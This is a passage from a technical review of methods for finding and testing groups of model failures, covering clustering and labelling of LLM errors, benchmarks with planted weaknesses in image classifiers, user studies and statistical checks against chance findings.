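The paper includes a proof that micro search can confirm a failure mode. If every variant of a failed question has a probability of at least p of failing too, then n variants produce at least one further failure with a probability of at least

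1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The formula is right, but one more failure is weak confirmation. A model that failed 30% of all questions at random would meet the condition with p = 0.3, and it would fail at least one of five variants 83% of the time.

### Are the groups coherent and stable?

Many failures don't belong to any group. Across five models, HDBSCAN left between 32% and 51% of the failures that ProbeLLM found ungrouped. For Llama, 37% were ungrouped, compared with 61% and 77% of the failures found by two earlier search methods.

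Five annotators checked the groups with an intruder test, in which they saw four failures from one group and one from another and had to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 93% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the failures in a group have something in common, but they may share a topic rather than a kind of mistake. Huang and colleagues matched the intruder to the group by topic difficulty only "when possible", and an annotator can pick out a question about doses among four about loans without considering the mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the annotators also rated the written descriptions 4.3 for faithfulness to the examples and 4.5 for usefulness.

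The same annotators judged 94% of the reference answers correct. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers the question correctly counts as failing it. DeepSeek V3.2 failed 36% of the questions derived from the MMLU benchmark. If 6% of all the MMLU-derived questions had wrong reference answers, they could account for one in six of its failures.

Huang and colleagues also reran HDBSCAN with 25 combinations of settings, varying the minimum group size from 3 to 15 and a second density setting from 1 to 9. For each pair of failures that shared a group under at least one combination, they calculated the share of combinations that grouped the pair together. This share averaged between 0.55 and 0.82 for the four models they tested. They describe the groups as largely stable, which is generous at the lower end. An average of 0.55 means that, under 45% of the combinations, a typical pair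 was split up or had at least one failure discarded as noise. A high average doesn't prove that the groups are useful, since it would be 1 if every combination put all failures into one group.

### Labelling errors instead of clustering vectors

ErrorMap, by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, groups failures using a language model rather than embeddings. The model, gpt-oss-120b, reads the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and identifies the first major error. Then it gives that error a short label, such as "Incomplete solution set". ErrorMap ignores later errors because they often follow from the first.

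The labels then go back to the language model in batches of up to 500, with a count of how often each occurs. It proposes at most 25 categories from the first batch, revises them as it reads further batches, and reviews the final list for overlaps. Finally, it assigns every label to a category. The procedure can then repeat within each category, to a depth of three levels.

Two failures from the study show how this differs from grouping by topic. A Gemini model had to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers. It found all three orderings of 1, 10 and 10 in its working, then gave only one as its final answer. GPT-4o, asked what the drug Tasmar contains, named the active ingredient but left out the inactive ones that the reference answer lists. An embedding of the questions would place algebra and pharmacology far apart, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use both cases to illustrate incomplete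 answers. Whether the Tasmar reply counts as a failure depends on the reference, because many people asking that question would have been satisfied with it.

This procedure produced ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of 17 categories. The table gives the eight most common categories and their shares in a separate count for three difficult benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH).

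| Category | Share of errors, all datasets | Share of errors, three reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | under 1% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% | under 1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |

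The shares depend heavily on the choice of tests. Of the 35 datasets behind ErrorAtlas, 14 test whether a model calls software functions correctly and 8 are medical, so a different collection would give a different ranking. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, so weaker models, which fail more often, have more influence. The fixed list works better for comparing two models on the same test. On one set of benchmarks, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro made markedly fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. Clusters are harder to compare because each run produces new ones.

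### How reliable are the labels?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the categories cover 95.2% of the errors, which is not surprising because they built the categories from these same errors. To measure accuracy, they gave another language model an error with its assigned category and one other category chosen at random, and asked which fitted better. The model chose the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most random alternatives are easy to reject, such as "unjustified refusal" for a wrong sum. The test seldom compares categories that can be hard to tell apart, such as a missing element and a misread specification.

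In a harder test, the team reworded the instructions, had the same errors labeled again, and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45% of the pairs, the labels shared a concept but one was only part of the other. In another 30%, they differed in specificity, and in the remaining 25%, they referred to different errors. Developers should therefore be cautious when reading a single label, although the totals may be steadier if such changes partly cancel out.

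The categories were fairly stable. With reworded instructions and a 15% sample instead of 10%, the new list matched the old one with 88% precision and recall, by the team's own comparison. With a smaller language model and a 5% sample, recall fell to 52%. Because the model and the sample size changed together, the experiment can't show which caused the drop.

For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the resulting distribution of errors resembled one the benchmark's creators produced by hand. But the comparison covered only the totals, and two methods can agree that about 12% of errors are miscalculations while disagreeing about which errors those are. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that one mistake can fit several categories. A model whose answer has mRNA carrying amino acids to the ribosome may have a fact wrong or may have confused two molecules, so a category names the mistake but not necessarily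 its cause.

### Failures in a chain of steps

When a task passes through several model calls and tools, a developer also wants to know which step failed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement*, use this information to repair such workflows automatically. A language model reads the record of each failed run and extracts the step that caused the failure and a brief error message. Each failure's vector consists of an embedding of the message and a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the step. A Gaussian mixture with 5 to 10 components groups the vectors. For the largest group, a language model proposes five edits to the workflow. The system tries each edit on ten failures from the group and keeps the one that repairs the most.

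The construction of these vectors makes it easy for such groups to get a good silhouette score. The step markers alone add 2 to the squared distance between failures at different steps. If all the embedded messages were 0.6 apart, whatever they said, failures at the same step would be 0.6 apart and those at different steps would be √(0.36 + 2), or 1.54, apart. Grouping by step would then give a silhouette score of (1.54 − 0.6)/1.54, or 0.61, even though the messages did nothing to separate the groups. So if the groups scored 0.42 and groups made from another representation of the same failures scored 0.11, the gap might only mean that one representation marks the step and the other doesn't. It wouldn't show that the members of a group share a kind of mistake, or that the language model identified the right step.

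A more useful test of a group is to try one edit to the workflow on ten of its failures. If the edit fixes most of them, they had something practical in common. But language models can give a different answer on a second attempt, so some of the ten might have succeeded without the edit. Rerunning the unedited workflow on the same ten would show how many.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what happens without the clustering. Accuracy fell from 55.9% to 51.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 94.3% to 91.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. The HumanEval result is weak evidence because they set aside only a tenth of each benchmark for testing. That is about 16 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the difference amounts to less than half a problem. They also warn that their embeddings may fail to separate distinct kinds of failure, and that repairing the largest group first can leave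 a rare but catastrophic error in place.

### Can the methods find patterns that are known to exist?

None of these studies compared its groups with a known right answer. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues did so in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), while investigating a disappointing earlier result. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had clustered GPT-3.5's failures on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, and taught people the resulting patterns, but the people's accuracy when working with the model didn't improve. The model may have had no patterns worth teaching, or the method may have missed them.

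To decide what is worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues use two measures. Let W be the set of instances that the model got wrong, C the set it got right, and G the group that fits a description. Then

coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|.

Coverage is the group's share of all errors, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers for each right one. In the vehicle test, the night photographs and the daytime streets have similar coverage, 37.5% and 31.3%, but their error ratios are 1.5 (30/20) and 0.04 (25/575). Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, which means the model gets at least one in three wrong. They stress that the right threshold depends on the use, and that a lower one may suit medicine.

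They then grouped questions by labels that people had already assigned. MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, has a label for each of 49 curriculum standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. Five standards passed the threshold for GPT-3.5, covering 37.6% of its errors, and one passed for GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of its errors. In MMLU, two health subjects and all five mathematics subjects passed for GPT-3.5. So there were patterns worth teaching, at least by this definition. But because the threshold is absolute, it can't distinguish weakness in a particular subject from weakness across a whole field. When every mathematics subject passes, it is probably more useful to describe the weakness as mathematics in general than to list the subjects.

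The researchers treated these labels as the right answers and tested four ways of recovering them:

- **Direct prompting** gives GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asks what they have in common.
- **D5** shows GPT-4o both wrongly and correctly answered questions, asks for differences, and checks each proposed difference on samples from both sets.
- **IntegrAI**, the method of Mozannar and colleagues, looks for regions of the embedding space with many errors. A language model describes each region and revises the description when it also fits instances outside the region.
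- **Mapper graphs** divide the embeddings into small overlapping clusters, whose members lie close together and have vectors of similar length, and link the clusters that share members. The method merges linked clusters as long as this raises error ratio × coverage, and GPT-4o then describes the best of the merged groups.

Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Recall was the average, over all known patterns, of the best rating each pattern received. On the descriptions from direct prompting, o3-mini's ratings differed from a human judge's by 0.05 points on average.

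| Test and model | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| MMLU mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
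| MMLU health, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting did best in four of the seven tests and tied in another, although it is the simplest method and uses no embeddings. IntegrAI never scored above 3.13. Stringham and colleagues found that a description rated 4 usually contains enough detail to teach, while one rated 3 often leaves out something important. IntegrAI's description for abstract algebra, for example, included "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would fit most of mathematics. Poor descriptions like this may explain why the original teaching didn't help.

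Direct prompting may look better here than it would elsewhere. Like clustering the errors alone, it can report a subject as hard when it is only common. This didn't matter in MMLU mathematics, because every subject counted as a failure pattern, so any subject it named was right. The score also measures only whether a method finds the known patterns, with no penalty for false ones. D5 and IntegrAI also received the number of known patterns in advance, which a developer wouldn't have.

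The known patterns are all topics or skills, so the experiment doesn't test whether a method can tell arithmetic slips from misread questions. When the methods also received the model's step-by-step reasoning, recall rose in some tests and fell in others. For D5 on Claude 3 Opus, it fell from 3.33 to 2.42. Where recall fell, the descriptions tended to be about a problem's complexity or number of steps instead of its mathematical content. Such descriptions may be more informative about how the model fails, but they score badly when the right answer is a curriculum standard.

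The tested models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from their particular weaknesses. ProbeLLM's results suggest how quickly such patterns go out of date. It found 16 groups of failures for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, while the average error rate fell from 75% to 29%.

### Can people use the patterns?

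Stringham and colleagues suspected that the original study had also measured the wrong thing. A person may know that the model is unreliable on a question but be unable to answer it alone, in which case joint accuracy doesn't improve. They therefore asked people only whether they would use the model for a question, would not, or were unsure.

Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, judged 20 MMLU questions. They then learned the original study's descriptions of where GPT-3.5 does well or badly, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen improved. The average gain was 20 percentage points for participants without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it. A gain this consistent would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0009).

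The study had no group that answered twice without being taught, and part of the gain may come from learning how to use the "uncertain" option. Stringham and colleagues included five questions that matched none of the descriptions, so "uncertain" was apparently the right answer. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. If each person's 20 questions included all five, this rise alone would add about 16 points to the overall score, roughly as much as the average gain.

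The results for single subjects are more informative. Accuracy in predicting the model's success or failure rose from 13% to 87% on "global facts", which the descriptions mention, but fell from 64% to 12% on "moral scenarios", which they don't. Participants had learned that the model is good at questions related to sociology, and they seem to have applied this to moral questions. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the lesson and on only 3 afterwards. Something similar probably happened with machine learning, where accuracy fell from 50% to 8% after participants learned that the model is weak at quantitative calculations.

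## Do the groups lead people to real weaknesses?

Researchers have tested this in two ways. One is to plant weaknesses in a model and count how many an algorithm recovers. The other is to show people the groups, ask them where the model fails, and measure whether it does. The main studies of each kind, from 2022 and 2023, differ on which algorithm works best.

### Weaknesses that the researchers planted

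Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's weaknesses, so a group that matches no known weakness could be a false alarm or a discovery. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 with SpotCheck, a program that generates pictures of coloured shapes. A picture may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text, and the program varies their size, colour and texture as well as the background. A classifier has to detect whether the picture contains a square.

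Each planted weakness is a combination of five to seven features, such as an orange striped square and some text on a speckled background. Plumb and colleagues mislabelled every training picture that fitted the combination, so the classifier learned to get such pictures wrong, but they labelled the test pictures correctly. They made 100 configurations this way, each with its own kind of pictures, its own classifier and one to three weaknesses. The classifiers were right on about 99% of the pictures outside the planted weaknesses and on almost none inside them, so any weaknesses that nobody planted could cause only a few errors.

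Each algorithm then searched the test pictures that contained squares and could return up to ten groups. For a returned group G and a planted weakness W,

precision = |G ∩ W| / |G|.

G belongs to W if its precision is at least 80%. Let U be all the groups that belong to W, put together. Then

recall = |U ∩ W| / |W|,

and the algorithm has discovered W if recall is also at least 80%. The *discovery rate* is the share of planted weaknesses that the algorithm discovers. The *false discovery rate* is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted weakness.

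Suppose the 50 night photographs in the vehicle test were a planted weakness, and an algorithm returned a group of 42 photographs of streets at night and 18 of underground car parks. The group would have a precision of 42/60, or 70%, so it would count as a false discovery, although a developer could learn something from it. If the algorithm instead returned two groups, one of 22 night photographs taken in rain and one of 20 taken in dry weather, each would have a precision of 100%. Together they would cover 42 of the 50 photographs, or 84%, and the weakness would count as discovered.

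| Method | Synthetic pictures: discovery rate | Synthetic pictures: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Barlow, a method from 2021, divides the images with a decision tree. COCO and OpenImages are large collections of everyday photographs.

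The false discovery rates are probably lower than the rate a developer would see after inspecting all ten groups. Plumb and colleagues counted only as many of the top-ranked groups as an algorithm needed to reach its discovery rate, and they left out configurations in which it discovered nothing.

### From coloured shapes to photographs

On COCO, the classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. A planted weakness was either a single kind of object, such as zebras, or a combination, such as elephants with people. Although Plumb and colleagues made discovery easier by lowering both thresholds from 80% to 50%, the scores fell sharply. PlaneSpot found just under half of the weaknesses, and Spotlight found one in seven.

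Planting was also less reliable with real photographs. Plumb and colleagues counted a weakness as planted only if the classifier's recall was at least 20 points lower inside the group than outside it. They dropped 25 of the 90 configurations because at least one intended weakness in each failed this check.

Part of the fall may come from how the algorithms are scored. A classifier trained on real photographs also has weaknesses that nobody planted, and the scoring doesn't count these as correct when an algorithm reports them. For the same reason, Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate a false discovery rate on COCO.

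The OpenImages scores are higher, but that test was easier. Every planted weakness was one kind of bird, such as chickens, and an algorithm had to cover only 30% of it. PlaneSpot scored four points higher than Domino on that test, but each score had a standard error of five points, so the two did about equally well.

### Which weaknesses do the algorithms miss?

All four algorithms found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a classifier had more of them. Many earlier tests, including those of Eyuboglu and colleagues, planted only one weakness in each model, so they probably made the methods look better than they are. The number of weaknesses can also change how the algorithms rank. On COCO, Domino beat PlaneSpot when there was one broad weakness, but PlaneSpot did better when there were two or three.

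Narrow weaknesses are also harder to find. On the synthetic pictures, every method except Spotlight found fewer weaknesses as the number of defining features rose from five to seven, and on COCO all four methods were worse at finding combinations than single objects. This makes the methods less useful to a developer, who is more likely to have noticed a broad weakness already.

The kind of feature that defines a weakness also affects how easily the methods find it. All four had more trouble with a weakness that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. The kind of feature made less difference to PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own activations, than to Domino and Barlow, which use another model's vectors.

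To find out why the algorithms missed some weaknesses, Plumb and colleagues checked which groups the pictures from those weaknesses were in. PlaneSpot had put 57% of them in groups made up mostly of pictures from several planted weaknesses, and nearly all the rest in groups with too many unrelated pictures. Domino had put 36% in groups that mixed weaknesses, 24% in groups with too many unrelated pictures, and 38% in correct groups that together covered too little of the weakness.

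A merged group contains real failures, but it can still mislead a developer. Suppose the vehicle classifier fails on buses at night and on lorries in fog, and an algorithm returns both in one group. A developer might describe the group as "poor visibility" and collect photographs of every vehicle in every kind of bad weather, or might notice only the buses and miss the lorries.

### How natural are planted weaknesses?

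Few real models have a weakness because somebody mislabelled every training example of one kind. Plumb and colleagues used this method because the alternatives were less reliable. When they mislabelled half of the pictures in each group, the classifier learned all the intended weaknesses in 36 of 50 configurations. When they mislabelled 30%, it did so in 5 of 50. Leaving the group out of the training data never produced the intended weaknesses, because the classifier handled the unfamiliar combinations of shapes well enough.

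Mislabelling, like reliance on a spurious cue, probably makes a weakness easier to find in the classifier's activations, because the network has to represent the mislabelled combination of features to give the opposite answer. The synthetic test may therefore favour PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use those activations.

One way around this is to start from failures that occurred naturally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, ran four object detectors on more than 12,000 photographs and pooled their errors. Three experienced researchers looked through the errors and described 21 recurring failures, such as dumpsters that look like trucks. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking every instance that fitted these descriptions or those in a similar list for a model that outlines objects.

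The adapted clustering method FACTS did poorly on the detection failures. On average, 28% of the ten instances it ranked highest for each failure belonged to that failure. *GH-ESD*'s own method, which describes possible weaknesses in words and then looks for matching instances, reached 73%. The comparison puts FACTS at a disadvantage, because FACTS handles only whole images. Zhang and colleagues marked a photograph as an error if any box in it was wrong, so a street with nine correctly detected cars and one missed bicycle counted as a failure.

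Much of *GH-ESD*'s success came from guesses that a language model made from a short description of the task, without seeing the detectors' errors. These guesses alone scored 62%, while hypotheses drawn only from the photographs scored 21%. Many weaknesses seem foreseeable, at least those that three experts would notice and put into words. The benchmark leaves out any weakness the experts overlooked, and Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer wherever an error fitted none of the experts' descriptions. A method therefore gets no credit for finding something unexpected, and the test has fewer distracting errors than a developer would face.

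### The 2026 comparison

The newest of these benchmark scores come from Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*. They compared six methods on four datasets, each with two groups on which the models are known to do badly:

- Waterbirds, with land birds in front of water and water birds in front of land
- CelebA, with blond men and heavily made-up women, where the model predicts a person's sex
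- MetaShift, with cats outdoors and dogs indoors
- MNIST-Sum, with two pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add up

Each known weak group was paired with the best-matching group that a method returned. *Precision@10* is the share of the returned group's ten most typical images that belong to the known group. I call the same share across all of the returned group's images its purity.

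| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

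Each cell gives Precision@10 and then purity for one of the three kinds of model in the study. K-means is a standard clustering algorithm that does not use the model's errors, and HiBug2 searches combinations of labelled attributes.

Domino's result on Waterbirds shows that the two measures can differ widely. About seven of the ten most typical images in the group it found belonged to the known weak group, but only 17% of all the images in it did. A developer who looked at those ten images would get the right idea of the weakness, but most of the images in the group would not be examples of it.

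CB-SLICE scores highest almost everywhere, but it had access to labels for the attributes that define the weak groups, such as the background behind a bird or blond hair. It works only on models that first predict labelled concepts and then derive their answer from them, and in these tests the concepts included those attributes. Of the other methods, only HiBug2 received such labels directly. The task was therefore closer to checking a list of tags than to finding a weakness that nobody had labelled.

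CB-SLICE also groups only the errors, which raises its purity. The accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report for Waterbirds imply that the model made about 115 errors, including 28 on land birds in front of water and 23 on water birds in front of land. A random selection of these errors would therefore have an average purity of about 22%, which is higher than Domino's, while a random selection from all the images would have less than 3%. CB-SLICE's purity is 70%, so it does separate the weak groups from other errors.

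The methods also had different numbers of groups. Konforti and colleagues used the silhouette score to choose the number for Domino, which gave four groups on Waterbirds, though Domino normally fits 25. CB-SLICE had ten. A method with more groups has more chances of a good match, and small groups tend to be purer.

Such choices can change a score greatly. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect Precision@10 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues made the weak groups as rare in the images the methods searched as they are in the training data. Only 1.2% of the searched images showed water birds in front of land. In the dataset's official validation set, each type of bird appears equally often in front of land and water, which makes these groups much easier to find.

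### What fifteen people concluded

In 2023, Johnson and colleagues tested whether people draw correct conclusions from the groups. They trained a small image network on COCO without planting any weaknesses and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four groups per object. As a baseline, the researchers added four random selections of photographs in which the network had missed the object.

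The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, the student looked at 20 photographs with the errors outlined in red, wrote one hypothesis about where the model underperforms, and marked the photographs that fitted it. Three students reviewed each of the 60 groups, which gave 180 hypotheses.

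Johnson and colleagues found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses and dropped the other 44. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the same object.

By this standard, 35% of the hypotheses were correct when students had seen 20 random errors, 49% when they had seen PlaneSpot's groups and 73% when they had seen Domino's. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about one in four testable hypotheses would have led a developer to look for a weakness that was absent or smaller than 20 points.

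Of the 136 hypotheses that weren't dropped, 70 (51%) were correct. Among all 180 hypotheses, the share would be 39% if the 44 dropped ones were all wrong and 63% if they were all right.

### Coherent groups and confident readers

The students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the photographs, about 13 of 20 compared with 9 of 20. But among the algorithms' groups, the number of photographs a description fitted had almost no relation to the size of the accuracy gap (rank correlation 0.08). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups.

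Coherence may still help to distinguish an algorithm's groups from random selections of errors, which were less coherent and led to correct hypotheses less often. But a neat description of an algorithm's group is not evidence that the model does badly on everything that fits the description, because the group may contain mainly the matching examples that the model misclassified.

People also read the same group differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. For one of PlaneSpot's groups, for example, all three wrote that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. This count was generous towards agreement, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

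More than one of the three students may be right, even though they disagreed. If a model fails on dark, rainy streets, "at night" and "in the rain" could both describe real weaknesses. But their disagreement shows that a finding depends partly on who looked, so a team would benefit from having several people describe a group separately and then testing every description.

### How far can these percentages be trusted?

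The share of correct hypotheses depends heavily on how the researchers chose the test photographs. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank candidate photographs by their similarity to the hypothesis, and CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views higher. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 broccoli photographs that CLIP ranked highest, compared with 58% of all broccoli photographs. Their main analysis therefore compared two samples that were both selected using CLIP.

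This correction can go too far. Suppose the network finds the broccoli in 60% of the photographs that match "broccoli with other food". That is 28 points below 88%, so the hypothesis counts as correct, even though the network does slightly better on these photographs than on broccoli in general. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all photographs of the object as the comparison. In a third version, they also ranked candidates by how much better each one fitted the hypothesis than a plain description such as "a photo of broccoli".

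| Students saw | Main analysis | Compared with all photographs of the object | Also with the different ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot's groups | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino's groups | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino comes first and random errors last in every column, but the overall share of correct hypotheses ranges from 37% to 68%. The alternative ranking found more photographs that matched, but they were also harder for the network. In a small trial with five descriptions, the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was 30% with the alternative ranking and 47% with the original.

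Johnson and colleagues also tried thresholds other than 20 points. Domino was significantly better than random errors at every threshold they tried from 10 to 40 points, but PlaneSpot was significantly better only at 30. These tests treated the hypotheses as independent, although each student wrote 12 of them and three students described each group, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from the same number of independent hypotheses.

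Domino did better than PlaneSpot here, although PlaneSpot ranked higher in SpotCheck and on COCO with planted weaknesses. This may be because Domino groups images by CLIP's vectors, which could make its groups easier to describe correctly. The test may also have favored Domino. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find the matching photographs, apparently among the same test images that the algorithms had searched. Their samples could therefore include some of the errors that had led to a hypothesis, and this may have happened more often with Domino's groups. The difference could also be partly chance, since it fell just short of significance in the main analysis (p = 0.059).

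The study is weaker evidence about specialists. COCO shows everyday objects, which take no expertise to recognize, whereas a radiologist might see a pattern in X-rays that a student would miss. The students also had to write a single description for each group. In a pilot without this rule, people often joined two, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". Two descriptions may have been the better answer when an algorithm had merged two weaknesses into one group.

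The students also couldn't explore beyond a fixed grid of 20 photographs. Several wanted to see more, including one who wanted to retrieve other images to check a description. An interactive tool such as VISLIX might lead to better hypotheses, but Yan and colleagues didn't measure how many of their engineers' hypotheses were correct.

### What later studies add

In a later user study, reported in *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared the tool with its predecessor on a classifier of bear species. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, including the coherence of its groups and their value for debugging. The students in the 2023 study found PlaneSpot's groups easier to describe than random errors, but about half of the testable hypotheses they drew from those groups were wrong. A unanimous preference is therefore weak evidence that a tool leads people to real weaknesses.

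*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for choosing test examples. It uses a language model to check whether each text in a dataset fits a description such as "comments about Muslims". A developer can then compute the accuracy on the whole group instead of on a sample of the closest matches. Checking a dataset of 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per description, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

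On 26 groups with known members, the language model's selections had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76% in the best configuration. The accuracy estimates were more dependable than the selections. The model under test was significantly less accurate than average in seven of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false positive. But SemSlicer can't suggest which description to try, so a developer still needs a cluster, a map or a hunch to start from.

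## How can an apparent failure mode be tested?

Suppose a model detects the zebras in 90 of 100 photographs that show zebras with people. A slice discovery algorithm looks for errors, so it may return only the ten photographs on which the model failed. These ten form a coherent group, and the model's accuracy on them is 0%. A developer who describes the group as "zebras with people" will expect the model to fail on such photographs, although it gets nine out of ten right. If its accuracy on all zebra photographs is also 90%, the model is no worse at detecting zebras when people are present.

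Including some of the successes doesn't solve the problem. If the algorithm returns the ten errors and ten of the 90 correct photographs, the accuracy in that group is 50%, far below the true 90%. Johnson and colleagues consider this kind of selection a natural result of designing algorithms to return groups with many errors, so making the groups more coherent won't remove it.

### The worst of a hundred groups

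Even a group that includes every matching instance can mislead, because some groups have high error rates by chance, as with the red islands on a map. If the error rate is 8% on every kind of image and a developer checks 100 separate groups of 20 images, there is an 84% chance that at least one group contains five or more errors. On new images of the same kind, that group's error rate would fall back to about 8%.

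Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) give a real example in *Measurement Under Selection*, using Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. They split the questions into two halves and compared error rates for 34 properties of the questions and documents. In the first half, the error rate was 36 percentage points lower for documents dense in names and similar phrases than for the others. In the second half, the difference was only 5 points.

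The first result had a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 0.8% of the time if the property were unrelated to the errors. Adjusting for the 34 candidate properties raised the p-value to 0.28, so the result is much less convincing than it would be if only one property had been tested. The property may still have a small effect, but most of the 36-point difference was probably luck.

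### From a cluster to a test

To avoid both problems, a developer can proceed as follows.

1. Set aside part of the data at random, and look for clusters only in the rest.
2. Turn each promising cluster into a rule or a written description.
3. Collect all the held-out instances that fit, including those the model got right.
4. Compare the model's error rate on these instances with its error rate on the others.
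5. Correct for the number of descriptions tested.

The description of a failure mode has to be precise enough for two people to agree on whether most instances match it. Johnson and colleagues give the example of stop signs "far away from the camera", which doesn't specify a distance. For their own study, they wrote a guide defining what counted as a match. They also suggest that tools should retrieve instances that contradict a hypothesis. Most tools instead retrieve the instances most similar to the examples that suggested it.

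If a developer changes the description after seeing the held-out results, for instance from "at night" to "at night in the rain", testing the new description properly requires other data, because the developer chose it partly because it fits those results.

### Finding all the matching instances

The third step takes a lot of work if nobody has tagged the data. For text, the developer can use SemSlicer, the tool from *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, which turns a description into a yes-or-no question. In the most accurate automatic version, GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller language model uses these answers as examples to label every text in the dataset. The smaller model isn't shown which texts the model under test got wrong, so it can't favour the errors as a slice discovery algorithm does.

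A keyword search would be simpler but would miss too many examples. Only 5.9% of hotel reviews that discuss the location contain the word "location". Even a search pattern written after reading 30% of these reviews, with phrases such as "far from" and "close to", found only 65% of them.

SemSlicer's mistakes can hide a real weakness or make one appear where there is none. In one dataset, a classifier of toxic comments was right 93.5% of the time overall and 75% of the time on comments that mention Black people. On the comments that SemSlicer selected for this group, its accuracy was 79%, so the gap from overall accuracy shrank from 18.5 points to 14.5. The gap usually shrinks when unrelated texts get into a group. In another dataset, a classifier's accuracy on texts about gay people was 70.6%, slightly above its average of 69.4%. On SemSlicer's selection it was 63.8%, which made the group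 look like a weakness. The selection may have included texts about trans people, on which the classifier was right only 53% of the time.

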